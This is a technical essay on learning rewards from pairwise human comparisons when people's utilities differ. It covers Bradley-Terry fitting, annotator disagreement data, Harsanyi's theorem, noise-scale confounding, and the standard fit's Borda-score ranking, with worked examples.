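# Learning a population-average reward from pairwise comparisons when people's utilities differ

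## How rewards are learned from pairwise choices, and what changes when people differ

Preference learning infers what people value from the choices they make. AI developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. No equation defines a helpful answer, for example, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A developer collects many such choices and fits a reward model to them, which is a function that scores answers so that the ones people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The developer then trains a language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit Christiano and colleagues with introducing it and OpenAI's InstructGPT with showing what it could do.

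The usual method assumes that one scoring function fits everyone. But people comparing the same two answers often choose differently, sometimes because their preferences differ, such as when one person wants detail and another wants a short answer. Whether a single scoring function comes close to the population-average utility, the mean of people's utilities, depends on how people choose between answers.

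### From one choice to a reward model

The random utility model is the standard account of a single choice. Each answer has a utility for the person, a number for how much she values it. At the moment of choosing, chance adds a random amount to each utility (haste, mood, a misread sentence), and she takes the answer with the higher total. If the two random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability that she picks answer 1 works out to

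P(1 over 2) = σ(u₁ − u₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and σ is the logistic function. Equal utilities give the first option a 50% chance of being chosen. A utility gap u₁ − u₂ of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. Some authors include the amount of noise in the formula by writing σ(κ(u₁ − u₂)), where κ is the choice sharpness. When κ is high, even a small gap makes the choice nearly certain. Here κ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

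Fitting a reward model means running this formula backwards. Suppose the model currently scores answer 1 one point above answer 2, and so predicts a 73% chance that a person picks answer 1. The cross-entropy loss on one record is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person in fact did. That is 0.31 if she picked answer 1 and 1.31 if she picked answer 2. In general, with y = 1 for a choice of answer 1, y = 0 for answer 2, and r for the model's scores,

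loss = −[ y log σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(r₁ − r₂)) ].

Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss, which is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. If 73 people in 100 pick answer 1, the average loss is smallest when the score gap is about 1. A narrower gap gives too little probability to the 73 choices of answer 1, and a wider gap gives too little to the 27 choices of answer 2. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

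Most of the theory assumes that utility is linear in an answer's features. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) represent each answer by a list of features, such as the activations in a language model's last hidden layer, and each person by a vector of weights on those features, written θ here and β in the paper. An answer's utility to a person is the dot product of its features and θ. If x is the features of answer 1 minus those of answer 2, the person chooses answer 1 with probability σ(x·θ).

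In an example with two features, detail and warmth, answer 1 has one unit more detail and half a unit less warmth than answer 2, so x = (1, −0.5). A person with θ = (2, 2) has a utility gap of 1 and picks answer 1 with probability 73%. A person with θ = (1, 4) has a gap of −1 and picks it with probability 27%.

### From the reward to a trained model

The language model being trained is a policy, which gives a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. Training seeks the policy π that maximizes average reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and the reference policy π_ref, the model before preference training. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if that answer scored well only because the reward model was wrong about it. With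 the penalty, the best policy has a closed form in which π(answer) is proportional to π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer)/λ), where r is the reward. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7 when λ = 1 and by 7.4 when λ = 0.5.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves that formula for the reward in terms of the optimal policy, which gives r = λ log(π/π_ref) + constant. The constant cancels when this expression is put into the Bradley-Terry formula, so one can train the policy on the recorded choices with the same cross-entropy loss. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still relies on the choice model, as Raheja and Pochhi stress, and so still assumes a single utility function for everyone.

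### Noise within a person, differences between people

Annotators can disagree for two reasons. Each person's choices are noisy, so she might choose differently tomorrow. People also have heterogeneous utilities, meaning they value the same answers differently however carefully they choose. The Bradley-Terry model accounts only for the noise. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common modification that gives each annotator a separate sharpness. This accounts for differences in care among people who want the same thing, but not for people who want opposite things.

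Suppose 60 out of 100 people pick answer 1. All 100 might share a small utility gap of 0.41 in its favor, which gives each of them a 60% chance of picking it. Or 60 might firmly prefer answer 1 while 40 firmly prefer answer 2. With one anonymous vote per person, the two populations produce identical records. Comparing annotators does not distinguish the populations either, because two people drawn at random agree 52% of the time in both cases (0.6² + 0.4²). Asking the same person twice does help, because people repeat their choice 52% of the time in the first population and always in the second.

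Pooling makes the trouble for the standard fit exact. Draw a random person, show her a pair with feature difference x, and record the choice. The win rate of answer 1 is

E[σ(x·θ)],

with the average running over people. A single Bradley-Terry model can only produce σ(x·θ̂) for some one vector θ̂. Because σ is a curve and not a straight line, averaging its values over people is not the same as applying it once to a single set of weights.

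A small example shows the mismatch. Suppose answers differ only in detail, and A, B and C have two, one and zero units of it. Half the population has θ = 4 and the other half is indifferent, with θ = 0. A beats B in 74% of choices, the average of 98% and 50%, and B beats C in 74% as well. A beats C in only 75%, because the first half were already almost certain to choose the more detailed answer and the indifferent half still choose at random. In any Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Here that would be 2.86 × 2.86, or about 8.2 to 1, which means A would beat C in 89% of choices, so no scores for A, B and C can produce all three observed percentages.

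Pukdee and colleagues give the general condition. A Bradley-Terry model reproduces the data if and only if each answer can be assigned a positive number such that the odds in every compared pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. This is always possible with only two answers, but with more, a mixed population usually violates the condition, and the fitted model can then only approximate the data.

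### What the records usually contain

The typical preference dataset gives little help in telling the two kinds of disagreement apart. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two language models' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data, an average of fewer than three votes per user (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). In some other datasets, annotators give many labels, but the published data does not link the labels to individuals. In others, no two people see the same item. One of the human datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a single labeler for most of its comparisons.

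In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare Community Alignment, a dataset they collected at Meta, with two older datasets, HH and PRISM. HH is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and PRISM was built to study diverse preferences.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Labels linked to a person | Median comparisons per person | Annotators per prompt |
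|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | No | Unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 19 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The 115 people who labeled HH made 169,352 comparisons, nearly 1,500 each on average. The release does not show who made which comparison, so the labels are effectively the same as if each had come from a different person. Most of the theory assumes this kind of data, with anonymous annotators who each make one or a few choices.

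### How much annotators disagree

When several people do judge the same item, they often disagree. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the items, counting a tie as a verdict. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new annotators judged existing preference pairs and matched the original label 59% of the time, compared with the 63% agreement Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

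Agreement is much higher in other datasets. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where people compared how AI agents handled private information, annotators agreed on 78.1% of preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). The paper attributes this partly to filtering out samples with high disagreement, which also makes the dataset unsuitable for measuring how much people differ.

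None of these numbers is evidence of different tastes by itself. Two people with identical utilities agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²) when the options' utilities differ by 1, so noise alone could account for the 59%.

The same caution applies to Jha's sharper comparison between pools. On the 2,885 MultiPref items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These reversals need not mean that the pools have different utilities, because four people with identical utilities and a utility gap of 1 between the responses would produce them in about 21% of the cases where both pairs are unanimous, leaving ties aside. Disagreement between the pools also hardly changed with the quality gap between the two language models being compared, at 48.1% for the closest third of items and 51.4% for the widest. This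 is more suggestive of different utilities, since wide gaps should reduce disagreement if everyone shared one utility function. The test is indirect, however, because a better model does not always write the better answer.

Repeat judgments measure the noise directly, but few exist. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A person who picked one answer with probability 80% on every pair would also agree with themselves about 68% of the time. That is not far above the 59% and 63% agreement between different people, but I would treat the small gap as only weak evidence that differences in taste explain little of the disagreement.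 The sample is tiny, the tasks differ, and each of the ten judged answers to their own queries, so no second person judged the same pairs.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched existing data for cases where one person had happened to rate two closely similar items, using ratings on a 100-point scale instead of choices. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

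Their results also make it harder to separate noise from taste. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the rest did, so their inconsistency was not just random variation around a shared view. Two perfectly consistent annotators may also differ only because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean supportive. They note that most preference datasets lack the repeated judgments needed to check any of this.

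Another approach is to compare averages over large groups, where individual noise mostly cancels. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 language models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British users under 35 and tenth among those over 54. Noise is unlikely to explain such a large shift. It is more likely to come from differences in topic, because participants chose what to talk about, and younger and older people may have asked the models different questions.

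Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, avoided that problem by drawing items for all 1,095 American and German raters from one pool. Ratings of the same item differed in 85.3% of cases, though this counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. The differences between groups are more informative. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Agreement within each group was still low (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44), and one cannot tell from the data how much of the remaining disagreement is individual taste.

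The best evidence about individuals comes from many choices by the same person. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who each chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Language models generated the answers, and the researchers selected them so that some expressed traditional or secular values and others emphasized security or self-expression. Scores averaged over each person's choices clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share of people scored far from them in every direction. Some of that spread must be noise, because only about 14 of the 20 prompts were relevant to these two dimensions.

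People's stated reasons also suggest that some disagreement comes from taste. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project with about 1,000 participants, one criterion for an answer about polygyny in rural Senegal was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context. Inattention does not produce opposing requests like these. Measuring the share of disagreement that comes from taste would require several people to choose between the same two answers and then choose again some days later, and none of these datasets includes that.

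## The population-average utility: definition, units and justification

If people value the same answers differently, a developer who trains one model for all of them needs a rule for turning many utility functions into one. Most of the theory uses the population-average utility. If u(a; θ) is the utility of answer a to a person with weights θ, then the population-average utility of a is

ū(a) = E[u(a; θ)],

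where E is the mean over people. In a linear model, u(a; θ) = φ(a)·θ, where φ(a) is the list of the answer's features. Averaging these dot products over people gives ū(a) = φ(a)·θ̄, where θ̄ = E[θ] is the mean utility vector. So one vector is enough to rank answers by average utility, however varied the population is.

Suppose half the population has θ = (2, 2) on detail and warmth and the other half has θ = (1, 4), like the two people in the earlier example. The mean vector is (1.5, 3). The two answers in that example have the same average utility, because the utility gaps of 1 and −1 cancel. If answer 1 had one unit more detail but only a quarter of a unit less warmth, its average advantage would be 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75.

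### What the direction of the mean determines

Aouad and colleagues look for any utility function that is ordinally consistent with ū, meaning that it ranks every pair of answers the same way ū does. This is a weaker goal than learning θ̄ itself. In a linear model, answer 1 ranks above answer 2 when x·θ̄ is positive. Dividing θ̄ by its length does not change that sign, so the mean utility direction θ̄/‖θ̄‖ determines every pairwise ranking. In the example, this direction is (0.45, 0.89).

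Conversely, if the answers are varied enough, two vectors that give the same ranking must point in the same direction. For any two vectors that point in different directions, some feature difference x has a positive dot product with one and a negative dot product with the other. If two answers differ by such an x, the vectors give opposite rankings of that pair. With only a few answers, there may be no such pair, and then a range of directions gives the same ranking.

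The direction of the mean doesn't show how strongly people care. It is the same for means of (1.5, 3) and (15, 30), although the second population cares ten times as much. This difference matters when training with a KL penalty, because the result depends on the size of the reward.

When θ̄ is zero, it has no direction. If half the population has weights θ and the other half has −θ, every answer has the same average utility. Aouad and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that exact ties in average utility almost never occur. A mean close to zero has a direction, but a small change in the population can turn it a lot. If half the people have weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0.01), the mean is (0, 0.005), and only the second feature affects average utility. If one percent of the population moves from the second group to the first, the mean becomes (0.02, 0.0049), which is 76 degrees from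 the old direction and points mostly along the first feature.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Its theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Each person has a ranking of lotteries, and an overall ranking orders them by how good they are for the group as a whole. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out three premises about these rankings in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

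**Each person's ranking obeys expected utility theory.** Under this assumption, every outcome can be given a number, its von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility, so that the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of that number. Real people often violate the assumption, and many put more weight on certainty than any set of VNM utilities allows. One can reply, in line with Greaves's reading, that the ranking is about what is good for a person, whatever she would choose. But that reply is less useful for reward modeling, which can only learn from choices.

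**The overall ranking obeys expected utility theory too.** The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967. If two patients need the same kidney and giving it to either would be equally good, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply giving it to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender can count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome, though that makes the theory harder to apply.

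**If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.** Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle. People who value equality have a reason to reject it. Suppose one coin toss makes one of two people rich and leaves the other poor, while another makes both rich or both poor. Each person has a 50% chance of wealth either way, so the principle treats the tosses as equally good, but the first always ends in inequality. Greaves also cites an objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who would defer to people about their own tastes but see no reason to defer to their factual beliefs. Two people may both welcome a bet with each other because each is sure of winning. Annotators may likewise agree on an answer because they share a mistake about the facts.

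By the Pareto principle, two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so the overall value of a lottery depends only on each person's expected utility. Overall value and individual expected utilities are both linear in the probabilities, so the function connecting them must also be linear. Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the weights can be positive by the Pareto principle.

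The theorem does not determine how much weight each person gets. Multiplying all of one person's VNM utilities by ten changes none of her choices between lotteries, but it gives her ten times the influence on an unweighted sum. Greaves accepts this objection and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Aouad and colleagues state the theorem with the extra condition that social preferences treat users symmetrically. This condition yields equal weights only after someone has decided what counts as the same amount of utility for two different people.

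Amartya Sen raised a separate problem about the scale of a single person's utility. Suppose a person is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. Her VNM utility for B is then halfway between her utilities for A and C. This could be because B is halfway between A and C in how good it is for her, or because she dislikes risk. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, describes the underlying complaint as a claim that VNM theory is only ordinal, while a utilitarian sum needs utilities whose differences are meaningful. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so there was none for VNM utility to misrepresent, and Harsanyi was entitled to supply one.

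Even if this reply succeeds, it does not quite apply to reward models. Aouad and colleagues note that their utilities are for definite outcomes, while Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries. The two kinds of utility come from different behavior. Someone who picks B over A 95% of the time and C over B 73% of the time has Bradley-Terry utilities of about 0, 2.9 and 3.9 for A, B and C. The same person might be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, which gives VNM utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Harsanyi's argument supports adding up VNM utilities, but preference data supplies Bradley-Terry utilities. A developer could partly address this by asking people to choose between policies, since a policy is a lottery over answers, but the usual datasets record choices between two definite answers.

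### Why only weighted sums survive unknown constants

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) defend the average without using lotteries. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and look for ways of combining the rewards that do not depend on anything the data does not determine.

Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choice probabilities, so the data can't determine the constant for each type. Suppose answer A is worth 2 to Ana and 7 to Ben, and answer B is worth 4 to each of them. The table shows how adding 10 to all of Ana's utilities affects rankings by the average utility, the lowest utility, and the product of the utilities (Nash welfare).

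| Rule | A and B at first | Ranked first | A and B after adding 10 for Ana | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest utility | 2 and 4 | B | 7 and 4 | A |
| Nash welfare | 14 and 16 | B | 84 and 56 | A |
| Average | 4.5 and 4 | A | 9.5 and 9 | A |

Only the average gives the same ranking both times. To generalize this, Shirali and colleagues write r for the list of all types' rewards for an answer, c for a list of constants, and f for the combining rule. They require f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) to be the same for every c, so it equals some function ψ(r₂ − r₁). Setting c = −r₁ shows that f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r). Substituting this into the requirement gives ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ), which is Cauchy's functional equation. Its continuous solutions are linear, so a continuous f must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant.

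The proof's conclusion that f is affine is slightly stronger than its premise supports. The premise requires only that the ordering of answers not depend on c, and the exponential of the average meets that condition without being affine. We can therefore conclude only that f must rank answers as some weighted sum does. The distinction doesn't matter for ranking, but a policy trained on the exponential would differ from one trained on the average.

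The result also doesn't require equal weights. Its conditions allow a rule that counts only Ben's utility, which is a weighted sum with weights 0 and 1, and they also allow rules with negative weights. Shirali and colleagues regard the equal-weight average as the natural choice because weighing people unequally would need strong justification. This is a moral argument, separate from the proof.

The result also assumes that an answer's score depends only on the rewards for that answer. It therefore doesn't cover the Borda score, which, as they point out, also depends on the alternatives. The result further assumes that the constants are unknowable. If everyone agreed that some option leaves all people equally well off, that option would fix the constants, and ranking by the lowest utility would make sense again. Aouad and colleagues do set the utility of an "outside option" to zero for everyone.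 This is only a convention when taking the average, but under a rule about the worst-off it would be a substantive claim that the option leaves everyone equally well off. The proposition therefore shows that ordinary choice data cannot support concern for the worst-off, but it doesn't show that such concern is mistaken.

The assumption with the largest consequences is that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Without it, the scale of each person's utilities is unknown, and an unknown scale, unlike an unknown constant, can change which option has the higher average. If Ana's utilities were three times as large, A would be worth 6 to her and B 12. The averages would then be 6.5 for A and 8 for B, and the ranking would flip.

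### The hidden unit

A person with sharpness κ and weights θ picks answer 1 with probability σ(κ x·θ). Her choices depend on κ and θ only through the product κθ. Someone with twice the sharpness and half the weights would have the same choice probabilities on every pair, so we cannot distinguish the two from any number of labels. Most of the theory sets κ to 1 for everyone, which measures each person's utility in units of her own choice noise.

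The unit doesn't matter for predicting one person's choices, but it can change which answer has the higher average utility. Suppose Ana picks the longer of two answers in 95% of choices, while Ben picks the shorter in 73%. With κ = 1 for both, the longer answer's utility is 2.9 higher for Ana and 1.0 lower for Ben. The mean difference is about +0.97, so the longer answer ranks higher. But perhaps Ana reads more carefully than Ben. If her κ is 4 and his is 1, her utility difference is only 0.74, the mean is about −0.13, and the shorter answer ranks higher. Both pairs of κ values predict exactly the same choices, but the ranking flips once Ana's κ is about three times Ben's.

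However, people don't need to share a noise level for the mean to point in the right direction. If each person's utility is measured in units of her own noise, the mean becomes E[κθ]. When sharpness is uncorrelated with taste, this equals E[κ]·θ̄, which points the same way as θ̄ even if some people are far more careful than others. The direction can be wrong when careful people want different things from careless ones. The PluriHarms ratings described earlier show some sign of this, since the less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings.

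Econometricians face the same problem when they model purchases or travel. They call it the confounding of scale and taste, because each fitted coefficient is a taste weight multiplied by a scale that shrinks as noise grows. They can estimate how noisy one group is relative to another by assuming that the groups share the same tastes, but here that would assume away the differences we want to account for. They can also divide every coefficient by the coefficient on price, which cancels the scale and leaves the amount a person would pay for each feature. But comparing people's utilities in money gives a rich person's wishes more weight than a poor person's. The method also requires prices, which comparisons between chatbot answers seldom include.

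Even with richer data, such as response times, the unit of utility may still have to be assumed. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model a decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold b. A person whose utilities for two answers differ by v picks the better one with probability σ(2bv), so consistent choices can come from a large difference or a high threshold. Their method recovers the average v from choices and response times by assuming that everyone has the same b, which they acknowledge amounts to assuming a common noise level.

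### Just-noticeable differences as a common unit

An older tradition in economics deliberately uses noise as the unit of utility. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count equally for everyone. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng quotes him as calling this "a first principle incapable of proof".

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to derive it from weaker premises in *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975). The main one is that a change is good if at least half the population prefers it and nobody prefers the status quo. People have no preference between options they cannot tell apart, so a noticeable gain for half the population outweighs an unnoticeable loss for the other half. In the limit, when the gain and the loss are both at the threshold of being noticed, social welfare is unchanged.

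Now take four people and make two such changes. The first raises persons 1 and 2 by one step and lowers persons 3 and 4 by one step. The second raises persons 1 and 3 and lowers persons 2 and 4. Persons 2 and 3 end where they began, person 1 is two steps up, person 4 is two steps down, and welfare is unchanged. Since this works for any two people, one person's step counts as much as another's, and social welfare is an unweighted sum of steps. A skeptic can object that the premise already contains this comparison between people, because it allows a just-noticeable gain for one half to outweigh an unnoticeable loss for the other, no matter who is in which half.

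Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive a similar sum from just-noticeable differences. They define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest difference that people detect at a set rate, typically 75% in psychology experiments. In their model, person i strictly prefers one bundle of goods to another only if the utility difference exceeds a threshold δᵢ. Their key axiom, Consistency, requires that when only one person's bundle changes, society strictly prefers the new allocation exactly when that person does, and is indifferent when she cannot tell the difference. A utility change of one threshold therefore counts equally for everyone, and the resulting sum gives each person's utility weight 1/δᵢ.

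In the Bradley-Terry model, the utility gap Δ that someone detects 75% of the time satisfies σ(κΔ) = 0.75, so Δ = 1.1/κ. Dividing Ana's gap by this threshold gives her an advantage of 2.7 just-noticeable differences from the longer answer, whether her gap is 2.9 with κ = 1 or 0.74 with κ = 4. Ben loses 0.9 just-noticeable differences, so the longer answer ranks higher in both cases. Setting κ to 1 for everyone is equivalent to the proposal to count just-noticeable differences equally, apart from the constant factor of 1.1. A developer can therefore defend the usual model as a moral convention without claiming that people are equally noisy.

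Whether the convention is good depends on where the noise comes from. Argenziano and Gilboa observe that a disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between the parking spot and the door, while others may not. This fits the view that the nearer spot matters more to the disabled driver. They also acknowledge that the calculation seems wrong in some other cases, and annotation looks to me like one of them. Someone who labels hurriedly at the end of a shift has a larger threshold and so gets less weight, though her stake in the answers has not changed. Consistency is also a premise about private goods, where one person's bundle can change while everyone else's stays fixed, but retraining a shared model changes the answers for all its users at once.

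### Rival targets

Shirali and colleagues give an example that separates several possible targets. Three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

By average utility, short and long summaries tie for first place, and medium ones come last.

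**The worst-off group.** If the aim is to make the lowest group utility as high as possible, medium is the best choice, because nobody gets less than 1. Chakraborty and colleagues designed the MaxMin-RLHF method for this aim. The objection to maximizing the average is that many small gains can outweigh a serious loss. For example, if 90 people gain 1 each and 10 people lose 5 each, the average rises by 0.4. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know which position in society they would occupy would choose the society whose worst position is best. Harsanyi thought that they would treat every position as equally likely and so maximize the average.

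The average can still protect a minority with strong feelings. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive answer has a utility of 1 for the majority and −10 for the minority, while the alternative has a utility of 0.5 for everyone. The offensive answer wins a majority vote, but its average utility is −0.1, below the alternative's 0.5. The worst-off rule protects the minority more, but it does so however much everyone else loses. It also requires a list of groups and a common zero point, which anonymous choices don't provide.

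**The Borda score.** Medium summaries also win here, beating each of the others in just 50.3% of choices. Borda has the advantage of needing only win rates, which anonymous votes provide, and the standard fit already produces its ranking under conditions set out in the next section. It also limits everyone's influence, because even a person with very strong utilities can contribute at most a win with probability 1 to any comparison. Shirali and colleagues call the win for medium summaries "mediocrity promotion". That criticism assumes that the two 4s in the table reflect strong feeling. If they reflect careful labeling more than strong feeling, medium may well be the sensible compromise.

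A more serious problem is that Borda depends on which alternatives the developer happened to sample. In one of their examples with two types of people, the average utilities of three answers are 4.5, 5 and 4. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the first answer above the second in the Borda ranking, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

**Proportional representation.** Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that conventional methods favor widely held opinions and are open to strategic manipulation. They want a policy that reflects each opinion in proportion to the number of people who hold it. They infer from pairwise comparisons which population distributions are possible, then build a policy with a proportionality guarantee and a limit on how much any group can gain by misreporting. In the summary example,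 a proportional policy would produce each length about a third of the time.

The average can also be manipulated. When utilities are measured in units of choice noise, a faction can make its preferences look more intense by always answering consistently. But proportionality satisfies fewer people when one answer suits most of them. If 60% of users want one answer, 40% want another, and all care equally, always giving the first satisfies 60% of them. A random 60/40 mix satisfies only 52%, because the answer is chosen independently of the user's group.

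*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward function with a weighted set of reward functions. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that favor the first answer should match the share of annotators who prefer it. If annotators split 60 to 40, a single reward can favor only one answer, so it misses the split by at least 0.4, a squared error of at least 0.16. Two opposed rewards with weights 0.6 and 0.4 match the split exactly. A developer can train one policy on each reward and then show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or sample one at random.

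Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. But finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exact vote shares. They also show that removing the most extreme rewards reduces accuracy only by a limited amount. They do not try to recover the real groups of annotators, because infinitely many populations produce the same vote shares.

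They object that the average hides disagreement that users could benefit from seeing. But the calibrated set records only how many people prefer an answer, not how much they care, and it does not determine which answer to give when only one is possible. It also treats every split vote as a difference in taste. In the earlier example, 100 people all slightly prefer answer 1 and each pick it 60% of the time. A calibrated set built from one vote per person would give 40% of its weight to rewards that favor answer 2, even though nobody prefers it.

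## What the standard cross-entropy fit recovers

The standard cross-entropy fit combines people's differing utilities in a definite way, although nobody designed it to do so. The resulting ranking can be the reverse of the ranking by population-average utility.

### A majority with little at stake

Suppose answer 1 is worth 1 more than answer 2 to 70% of people and 3 less to the other 30%. Its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so answer 2 is better on average. People in the larger group pick answer 1 with probability 0.731, and those in the smaller group with probability 0.047, so its win rate is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047, or about 0.526. With only one pair, a Bradley-Terry model can match any win rate exactly, so the fitted reward gap is log(0.526/0.474) = 0.10, which has the wrong sign.

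Making the minority's loss larger hardly changes the fit.

| Loss to the 30% | Average advantage of answer 1 | Win rate | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | +0.10 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 51.4% | +0.06 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |

Aouad and colleagues use this kind of example to show that the harm has no upper limit. When the loss is 3, the minority already rejects answer 1 in 95% of choices. A larger loss can only change the remaining 5%, so it lowers the overall win rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

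The result also depends on the sizes of the groups. Even if the minority's loss is enormous, the fit ranks answer 1 higher whenever the majority makes up more than 1/(2σ(1)), or 68.4%, of the population. With a majority of 60%, the fit would correctly rank answer 1 lower.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical case with the same structure. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grants less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but a minority lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

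### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

The same paper proves that, for any number of answers, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score, which is an answer's average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward function that can give each answer any score.

The proof starts from the condition for minimizing the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a), the score of answer a, to zero gives

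Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a beats c),

where the sums run over all answers c, and an answer counts as beating itself half the time. The right-hand side is the Borda score of a multiplied by the number of answers. The left-hand side is S(r(a)), where S(t) = Σ_c σ(t − r(c)). S is the same function for every answer, and it is strictly increasing. So a has a higher fitted reward than b exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

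If one answer wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore allow a small penalty on squared scores. The penalty adds another increasing term to the left-hand side, so the argument still holds.

The proof uses only the win rates, so it holds whether they come from noise, differences in taste or both. If everyone shares one utility function, the answer with the higher utility does better against every rival, so Borda score and utility give the same ranking. In a mixed population the two rankings can differ. With two answers, the one with the higher Borda score is the one most people choose, which is why the fit goes wrong in the 70/30 example.

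With three or more answers, the fit can go wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose 55 people value A, B and C at 5, 1 and 0, while 45 people value them at 0, 2 and 1, and nobody's choices are noisy.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 2.75 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Wins against A | – | 45% | 45% |
| Wins against B | 55% | – | 0% |
| Wins against C | 55% | 100% | – |
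| Borda score | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

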